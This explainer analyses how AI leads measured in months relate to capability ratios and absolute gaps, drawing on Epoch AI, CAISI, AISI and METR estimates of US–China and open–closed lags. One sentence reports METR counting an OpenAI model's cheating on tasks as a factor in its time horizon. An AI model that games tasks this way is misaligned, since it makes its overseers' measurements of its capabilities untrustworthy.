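# AI leads measured in months and in capability: what a constant lag means when progress is exponential

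## How a lead can be constant in months and growing in size

Governments, companies and commentators usually state a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) as a length of time, such as the number of months by which the United States is ahead of China, or one company is ahead of another. This number is how long ago the leader's best AI was as capable as the follower's best AI is now. It doesn't measure how much more the leader's AI can do today, because that also depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability grows exponentially, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows every month.

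Suppose that capability means task horizon, the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. The leader's best system has a task horizon of 16 hours, and the leader doubles that figure every four months. The follower is eight months behind. Eight months hold two doublings, so the follower stands at a quarter of the leader's level, which is 4 hours. Now let a year pass, with both of them improving at the same pace. A year holds three doublings, which puts the leader at 128 hours and the follower at 32. (These are round numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

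| Months from now | Leader (hours) | Follower (hours) | Absolute difference (hours) | Ratio | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 128 | 32 | 96 | 4 | 8 |

Over the year, the follower's lag in months has not changed, and the leader's horizon is still four times as long as the follower's. But the difference between their horizons has grown from 12 hours, or a day and a half of skilled work, to 96 hours, or twelve working days. It is therefore correct to report both a constant lag in months and a follower falling badly behind in hours.

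### The arithmetic of a constant lag

Write L(t) for the leader's capability at time t, D for its doubling time (the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles) and s for the lag, with all times in months. Exponential growth means

L(t) = L(0) × 2^(t/D).

The follower travels the same curve s months later, so its capability F(t) is whatever the leader had at time t − s:

F(t) = L(t − s) = L(0) × 2^((t − s)/D) = L(t) × 2^(−s/D).

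The follower therefore always has a fixed fraction of what the leader has. In the example the fraction is 2^(−8/4), or a quarter. Dividing, subtracting and taking logarithms gives the three results:

- Ratio: L(t) / F(t) = 2^(s/D)
- Absolute difference: L(t) − F(t) = L(t) × (1 − 2^(−s/D))
- Difference of logarithms, to base 2: log L(t) − log F(t) = s/D

The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's depends only on how many doublings fit into the lag, so it is the same at every date. Two doublings make a factor of 4, and three would make a factor of 8. The absolute difference grows over time. In the example it is always three quarters of the leader's level, so it also doubles every four months. The difference of logarithms counts the doublings between the two parties, which stays at two. The leader and the follower appear as parallel lines on a chart with a logarithmic axis, and as curves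 with a widening vertical gap on an ordinary axis.

The difference in hours can grow even when the follower shortens its lag. Suppose the follower halves its lag during the year, from eight months to four. It then stands at 64 hours when the leader stands at 128. The ratio has fallen from 4 to 2, but the difference has grown from 12 hours to 64. To hold the difference at 12 hours, the follower would have to cut its lag to about 17 days.

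If growth is linear instead, with the leader adding a fixed amount b each month, a follower s months behind always trails by b × s, and the ratio L(t) / (L(t) − b × s) falls towards 1 as L(t) grows. If the two sides again start at 16 and 4 hours with a lag of eight months, but each adds 1.5 hours a month, they reach 34 and 22 hours after a year. The difference is still 12 hours, but the ratio has dropped from 4 to about 1.5. After ten years they reach 196 and 184 hours, and the lead would not matter for most purposes.

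Growth that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another. If we score the two systems by the number of doublings above one hour, the leader has 4 points and the follower has 2. A year later they have 7 and 5. The difference stays at 2 points, as the third formula requires, while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. The ratio is meaningless, because ratios need a scale where zero means no capability, and zero on this scale means one hour, an arbitrary starting point. The same caution applies to composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number per model. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Those 8 points can't be converted into a percentage difference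 in capability.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, illustrates the same effect with two identical cars that accelerate up a highway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both are on the highway. He uses the example to correct an earlier essay, in which he had treated a lead counted in ideas as if it were a lead counted in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a developer needs ten times as many ideas that nobody else has in order to stay the same number of years ahead.

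As the cars show, an absolute difference grows under a constant lag whenever progress speeds up, not only when it is exponential. But the ratio stays fixed only under exponential growth. For cars that accelerate steadily, the ratio of the distances travelled falls towards 1.

### Lag, forward lag and catch-up time

"Months behind" can mean any of several quantities. All of them refer to the frontier, the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, so the reference point moves over time.

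The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. In principle, it can be calculated from past releases. If the follower now has a 4-hour system, the lag is the number of months since the leader first had one. But scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models every few weeks to several months, and that two models seldom have exactly the same score, so in practice even this figure needs some estimation.

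The forward lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In the running example it is also eight months, but only because the follower keeps doubling its horizon every four months. If chip shortages lengthened the follower's doubling time to six months from now on, it would need a year to get from 4 hours to 16, even though the lag today would still be eight months.

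Catch-up time is the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. It need not equal the lag. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the passage of the leader's knowledge to the follower by publication, imitation, hiring, theft or access to the leader's models. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining difference each month, so it helps a lot while the leader is far ahead and very little near the end. Once the leader halts, the follower slows as it approaches, and the catch-up time is longer than the lag.

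In Gan's main calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took the 12 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion to match it, so neither figure is evidence about any actual country. The exercise does show that the same lag can go with different catch-up times. A follower six months behind that keeps pace through its own research alone catches up in 6 months, and one that also has the leader's compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) needs only 4.4.

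In this model, the follower reaches today's frontier sooner if the leader keeps advancing than if it stops, because the leader's continued progress sustains diffusion to the follower. The forward lag is therefore shorter than the catch-up time.

### Whether a few months matter

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* claims that once AI can do all of this work, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even with no additional hardware. The doubling time would then keep getting shorter (superexponential growth), and eight months would contain more doublings than they do now. By the first formula, the ratio would rise even if the lag stayed the same.

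A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of a lead that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a position of superiority, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns ability, so a holder might be too cautious or scrupulous to use the advantage, or might try and fail. Whether a leader has such an advantage also depends on everyone else, so its own capability isn't enough to determine this. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy.

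In January 2026 President Trump said repeatedly that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". In *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, Tuquero (2026) checked this for PolitiFact, found experts and industry leaders who put China only months behind, and rated the claim half true. People disagree about whether a few months can be a lot.

Some argue that a lead of a few months matters little because the follower soon has whatever the leader has. An article in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread between rivals faster than earlier weapons did, with "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes a commercial version of the argument, that models are becoming cheap commodities and so the advantage passes to whoever deploys them best. Others hold that the same months matter more each year. Anthropic's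 *2028* (2026) describes a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 as "enormously advantageous", arguing that better AI speeds up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials and so widens the lead in those fields too. Kokotajlo conjectures that the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage shrinks in proportion as technological progress accelerates, from perhaps 30 years during the Industrial Revolution to 0.3 to 3 years during very fast AI-driven growth.

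Anthropic sells frontier models and wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in arguing for a long American lead. Its own scenarios also give less support than they might seem to for the importance of a *few* months. In the scenario it wants to avoid, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and Anthropic calls this neck-and-neck. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that general-purpose technologies take a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. His example is electrification, which changed militaries over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. A short lead in models would matter little if both sides needed ten years to put them to use. Ding does allow that AI could break the pattern if it speeds up its own development and adoption.

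Much of this disagreement is about which quantity to look at. In the running example, the follower will have a 16-hour system in eight months, as the sceptics say, but the leader will by then have a 64-hour one, as their opponents say. If a strategic question depends on a fixed level of skill, such as the skill needed to break into a power grid's software, the important quantity is how long the leader alone has that skill, and its progress beyond that level may add little. If the two sides' systems compete directly, the ratio or the absolute difference between their capabilities could well decide the outcome. Countries can also lead in things other than capability. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) finds the United States ahead in chips and models and China ahead in energy production.

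All three formulas take the lag s as given, but s stays constant only if the follower's doubling time equals the leader's. If the follower doubles every five months while the leader doubles every four, then after a year the follower is at 21 hours and its lag has grown from 8 months to 10.4. Real lags also vary. Epoch AI estimates that China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. People disagree about how automated AI research would affect the lag. Anthropic expects the American advantage in compute to compound. In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, Whitfill questions whether self-improving AI would lock in the American lead. Kokotajlo came to think that a lead in clock time tends to shrink when general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large part of that progress.

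## Measuring the lag in months

The formulas above take the lag as a known number, but nobody observes it directly. An analyst has to work it out from the scores and release dates of particular models, in four steps:

1. Choose an index that scores both sides' models on one scale.
2. Take the follower's best model.
3. Find the first of the leader's models that scored as high or higher.
4. Subtract the release date of the leader's model from that of the follower's.

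For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. K2.6 scores 151.6 in the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI published in May, just above OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0. The first American model above K2.6 is Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, at about 153.5. The lag is the time between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and K2.6, which is five months.

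But K2.6's score is almost halfway between those of the two American models. An evaluator who matched it to the closer one would choose GPT-5, which is only slightly closer, and report a lag of more than eight months. Drawing a straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro and finding the date at which it passes 151.6 gives a lag of just under seven months, using the same scores and dates as the other two estimates.

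### Steps, luck and unreleased models

The answers differ because the leader's record rises in steps, which seldom land exactly on the follower's level. The follower's steps matter even more. Between Chinese releases the lag grows by one day every day, and when a better Chinese model arrives it drops all at once. An American release doesn't affect the lag, because it doesn't change the date when the United States passed China's present level. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The distance between K2.6 and OpenAI's best model went from 6.1 ECI points to 7.8, while the lag grew by three days. The estimated lag therefore peaks the day before a better Chinese model comes out and is at a low point on the day of the release.

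Luck affects the measured lag because benchmark scores are noisy and the procedure picks out extremes. If the leader has several models near the follower's level, the first to reach it may have done so through a lucky score, which makes the match too early and the lag too long. The follower's best model may also have had a lucky score, which makes the lag too short. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. If K2.6 scored two points higher, it would match GPT-5.2, from December, and its lag would be a little over four months. If it scored two points lower, it would match GPT-5, and its lag would be more than eight months. An error of two points is plausible because Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, although some of that uncertainty probably shifts all the models together and matters less when we compare them.

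Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the true gap because the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Chinese developers can hold models back too, so release dates give the lag between the systems that exist only if both sides wait about equally long before releasing them.

### Looking back and looking forward

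The procedure starts from the follower's model and works backward. One can also start from the leader's model and measure how long the follower takes to match it, which gives the forward lag. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that a Chinese model first surpassed it in May 2024. The forward lag was therefore 14 months, the longest lag Epoch AI has found between the United States and China.

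This only works for old models, because the follower has not yet matched the newest ones. An average over the levels already matched leaves out the newest models, which would raise the average if the follower is slowing down. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for open-weight models has this weakness, because it measured the horizontal distance between the open and closed curves only at scores that open models had reached. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI looked back from the best open model available on each date.

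People also use the lag to reason about a pause, though neither measurement is suited to that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down AI development. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Even a precise lag would not settle the matter, because the relevant quantity in a pause is the catch-up time, which can be much longer than the lag.

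### What the measurements show

Epoch AI calculated China's average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14, from daily comparisons. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The newest models in the analysis date from December 2025, when no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

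Epoch AI's more recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the comparison serves as a proxy for the gap between the countries, though an imperfect one. For example, the open model that briefly matched the closed frontier in 2024, Llama 3.1-405B, came from the American company Meta.

Epoch AI's headline estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but this is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The October figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so the May estimate is well inside that interval. The October estimate also covers January 2023 to October 2025, while the May estimate covers only the first five months of 2026, and Epoch AI changed its method in between.

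The main official estimates come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the new flagship of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. To combine its benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

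p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plots capability against release date.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes largely from the choice of tests. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so mathematics alone would show hardly any lag. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that has models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

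Both parties have an interest in the answer, but CAISI's figure deserves more weight. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them are private, so developers can't tune their models to those. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* supports the point about private tests. It finds the same trend on public benchmarks and a separate private set, but the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on the private set. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private tests on Chinese models often rent them from third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. CAISI, however, ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware it configured itself, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

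The lag was shorter in CAISI's next full assessment, which covered a model from another Chinese developer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, so by release dates it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

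CAISI judged GPT-5 the closest American match to V4 Pro. It matched GLM-5.2, released less than eight weeks after V4 Pro, to an American model four months newer than GPT-5, which shortened the measured lag by about two months. Had CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5 as well, the same procedure would have given a lag of more than ten months. The result depends so much on which model is chosen as the match that it would be rash to conclude that China gained two months on the United States in the spring of 2026.

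The evidence for a widening gap isn't much better. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* attributes that finding to CAISI's report on V4 Pro, but CAISI itself writes only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months. The article contrasts the finding with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. Even a wider gap in points would not by itself mean that China is more months behind.

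For the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the lag in cybersecurity is the time that defenders with access to the best closed systems have to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI estimated this window at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's own cyber index, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. The same page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Since AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and looked at different models, the October cyber figure doesn't show that the window has widened since July.

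| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, average since 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Models to December 2025 | China and the US, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
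| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, via The Decoder | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The estimates made in 2026 range from four to eight months. Six months is a fair central guess for general capability, but the table doesn't support a claim that the lag has grown or shrunk by a month or two.

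### Why four months and 8 points don't match

Epoch AI's two figures for May 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 ECI points, seem inconsistent. Epoch AI has estimated that the frontier recently rose by 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, it gains only about 5 points in four months and takes six and a half to seven months to gain 8.

This is because Epoch AI used a lenient rule to measure the lag in months but not to measure the lag in points. To measure the lag in months, it redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time, a technique called bootstrapping. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the redraws. An open model that scores higher in only one redraw out of ten is probably weaker, but the rule counts it as having caught up. To measure the lag in points, Epoch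 AI subtracted the best open model's score from the best closed model's.

Epoch AI's lag becomes six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. At 14 to 15 points a year, six months of growth is 7 to 7.5 points, which is close to the measured 8 points (90 percent interval: 7 to 11). The steps in the record could easily account for the difference.

So the choice of rule alone moves the lag from four months to six. The lenient rule can also make the follower look closer than it is when the data is poor. The less testing a new open model has had, the more its score varies between redraws, and the easier it is for the model to come out ahead in 5 percent of them.

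We also can't subtract the four-month lag for open models from the seven-month lag for China and conclude that Chinese developers are three months behind the best open ones, because the Chinese figure uses a different rule, the one-point tolerance, and covers an earlier period. A lag in months is hard to interpret unless its source also gives the index, the dates and the rule for deciding that one model has matched another. The rule is the easiest of these to overlook because headlines almost never mention it.

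### Kimi K3 and the trouble with snapshots

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and within days estimates of China's lag ranged from almost nothing to half a year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, K3 ranked third, behind those two models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He suspected that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

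The official tests covered only cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but significantly below the most recent American models. In one exercise, the models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another, the models had to produce working exploits of browser flaws in 41 tasks. The most serious outcome was the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which K3 never achieved and the most capable American models achieved in 20 tasks on average. The assessment gives no figure in months, and its aggregate score for K3 rests on a single benchmark, so these results don't refute the claim of a small general lag. But they show that K3 had not erased the American lead in cybersecurity, a field that matters a good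 deal to governments.

Third place was consistent with all of these estimates, because a rank shows only how many models are better. A model can be third and still be months behind if two American companies have just released systems far better than anything before them. It can also fall in the ranking without getting worse when American developers release something new.

Four months later the standings had changed a great deal. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta stood between them. Some of that drop is due to a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. In October, analysts at Bloomberg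 Intelligence saw the American lead at a record low of 3 percent on another benchmark, LiveBench, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could reach nine months, up from the three to six that Mozilla had estimated for open models in September, if it became harder for Chinese developers to learn from American models' outputs. As further evidence of a wide gap, the article cites Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. It presents this as a gap in intelligence, but Epoch AI measured only cybersecurity.

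## Converting months into ratios and absolute differences

Epoch AI puts China's average lag at seven months. To convert this to a ratio, we need to know how much the leader improved in those seven months, which depends on the scale used to measure capability and how fast the leader was improving on it.

For task horizon, most growth rates come from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR (2026) found that the frontier's horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. For the ECI, the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year since late 2024 and a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)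 reports a rarer measure, the share of real research tasks that its agents completed alone, for March 2026 and for October, seven months later.

| Scale | Leader's growth | Ratio at a 7-month lag | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Doubles every 196 days | 2.1 | 8 hours |
| Task horizon | Doubles every 131 days | 3.1 | 11 hours |
| Task horizon | Doubles every 4 months | 3.4 | 11 hours |
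| Task horizon | Doubles every 89 days | 5.3 | 13 hours |
| Training compute | Grows fivefold a year | 2.6 | 61 percent of the leader's compute |
| ECI | 14 points a year | Meaningless | 8 points |
| ECI, OpenAI's version | 16.4 points a year | Meaningless | 10 points |
| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed | From 23 to 46 percent | 2.0 | 23 percentage points |
| Research tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed | From 13 to 35 percent | 2.7 | 22 percentage points |

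The differences in hours are based on an assumed 16-hour horizon for the leader. METR often rounds its 196 days to seven months, which would make the ratio exactly 2. The fivefold growth in compute is also an assumption.

The conversion should use the doubling time that held during the lag, so a seven-month lag calls for the doubling time over the last seven months. The fit since 2019 is a poor guide because it averages in several slower years. The fit since 2024 is closer to the present but may overstate the pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The frontier moved through that easier range in 2024 and early 2025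 (METR puts GPT-4o at about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60), which would steepen a trend line that starts in 2024.

That leaves a doubling time of 131 days, often quoted as four months, which gives a ratio slightly above 3. METR's uncertainty interval is 107 to 161 days, which puts the ratio between 2.5 and 4.0. On METR's previous, smaller set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days and the ratio would be 2.4.

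The ECI gives a rough check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. At 14 points a year, the rule implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The two figures are not fully independent, because the rule comes from the models that METR tested.

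All the task-horizon rows also assume that a seven-month lag on the ECI is a seven-month lag in task horizon, which may be false. Seven months is only an average, and Epoch AI's full range of four to 14 months gives ratios from 2 to 11 when the doubling time is four months.

### Why the hours are less certain than the ratios

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the frontier has been above that level since the spring of 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its latest values from METR's data file, lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of about 17.4 hours and a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55. If the leader's horizon is 3.4 times that of a follower seven months behind, its advantage could be 6 hours at the low end of that interval or 39 at the high end.

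The interval is so wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, METR timed people on only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR calculated three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and endorsed none of them: about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

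Systematic errors in time horizons distort differences more than ratios. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the ratio between leader and follower is still correct, but the difference in hours is 2.3 times too large.

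The absolute difference also depends on the reliability required. The early Mythos Preview has an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours. With the same ratio of 3.4, its advantage is about 2 hours at 80 percent reliability and 12 hours at 50 percent.

METR has since tried to raise the ceiling by using much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. On a task like that, a leader whose horizon on checkable tasks is three times the follower's may have no advantage, because neither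 side's systems can do it.

### Compute, revenue and completed tasks

Chinese developers are much more than seven months behind in training compute, so the ratio of 2.6, which assumes a seven-month lag, is too low. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI had already used more, 2.1 × 10^25, for GPT-4 in March 2023, which puts Qwen3-Max at least 30 months behind in training compute. On the ECI it was five months behind, since the first American model to score higher was o3, from April 2025. Two months before Qwen3-Max, the American company xAI released Grok 4, which used about 33 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI labels its figures for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for the true ratio to be 2.6.

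Revenue poses a different problem, because the formulas assume that the follower retraces the leader's path some months later, and its revenue doesn't. The only company selling a capability can charge a high price for it. A follower that offers the same capability seven months later has to compete with the leader's old and new models and everyone else's, so it can match the technology exactly and still earn much less.

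Figures on investment and use also favor different countries. Business Today, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times what China disclosed. The Index cautions that this probably understates Chinese spending, much of which goes through state-backed funds. A country can also invest a great deal without earning anything from it. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in 30 days. But that is only one marketplace, and a cheap model can process more text than an expensive one while earning less money. Neither figure shows how much more the leader's AI is worth.

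OpenAI's figures for completed research tasks come closest to directly measuring how much difference seven months makes. However, they compare the company only with its own past, and its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. The figures also don't show how widely success varied by type of work. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when they monitored training runs, but in 25 percent when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users.

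### How a constant lag can look like a closing gap

Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so scores cannot exceed 100%. As the leader nears that limit, the follower's score gets closer to the leader's even if the lag in months stays the same.

Suppose the leader's odds of answering a question correctly (its successes per failure) double every four months, and the follower is always seven months behind. The leader starts with one success for every eight failures.

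| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference (points) | Follower's failures per failure of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 3.6% | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 50.0% | 22.9% | 27.1 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 88.9% | 70.4% | 18.5 | 2.7 |
| 36 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Although the lag stays at seven months, the difference in scores falls from 27 points to 3.5 between the first and third years. By that measure, the follower has almost caught up on this benchmark. But it also goes from failing one and a half times as often as the leader to failing more than three times as often, so it has fallen further behind in the ratio of failures.

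Several of the best-known claims about Chinese AI rest on percentages. According to Business Today, Stanford's AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The article doesn't name the score, and without it the figure is hard to interpret. Many rankings use chess-style ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. If the leader had a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent would be about 39 points, and people would prefer its answers about 56 percent of the time. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so if the organisers subtracted 500 points from every rating, the same lead would become 4.1 percent.

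The Index's better evidence is that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025. It is better because changing the scale cannot reverse which of two scores is higher. But on Epoch AI's ECI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The two sources must therefore be using different tests, and their results would still conflict if reported in the same units.

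Bloomberg Intelligence reports the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, drawing on LiveBench, which averages scores out of 100 across several subjects. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. By October it was about 3 percent, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. TNW doesn't specify whether 6 percent means 6 points or 6 percent of the American score, but if the leading model scores around 80, the two differ by only about a point.

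The ceiling alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 9 percent to 3 percent. If the leader scored 80 in May and the follower scored 71, a follower that stayed seven months behind would still have trailed by about 7 points in October. So some of the fall probably reflects a shorter lag after new Chinese releases, at least on the skills that LiveBench tests.

Converting that 3 percent into months requires a growth rate. If the best score rises by 10 points a year, a 3-point gap equals less than four months. If it rises by 5 points a year, the gap is about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average since 2023. In the same China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months, but nobody could derive that estimate from the 3 percent alone.

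### When "the gap is widening" means something

In the running example, the gap grows every month when measured in hours but stays the same when measured in doublings. On a score with a ceiling, it would eventually shrink. All of these scales rank the systems in the same order and give the same lag, so we can't determine from the data which scale is right.

A constant lag produces a widening gap on a scale where progress is speeding up and a narrowing gap on a scale where it is slowing down, so anyone can get either result by choosing the scale. The claim that the gap is widening is meaningful only if the unit measures something people care about, so that one more unit is worth about as much to a party that has a hundred as to a party that has ten.

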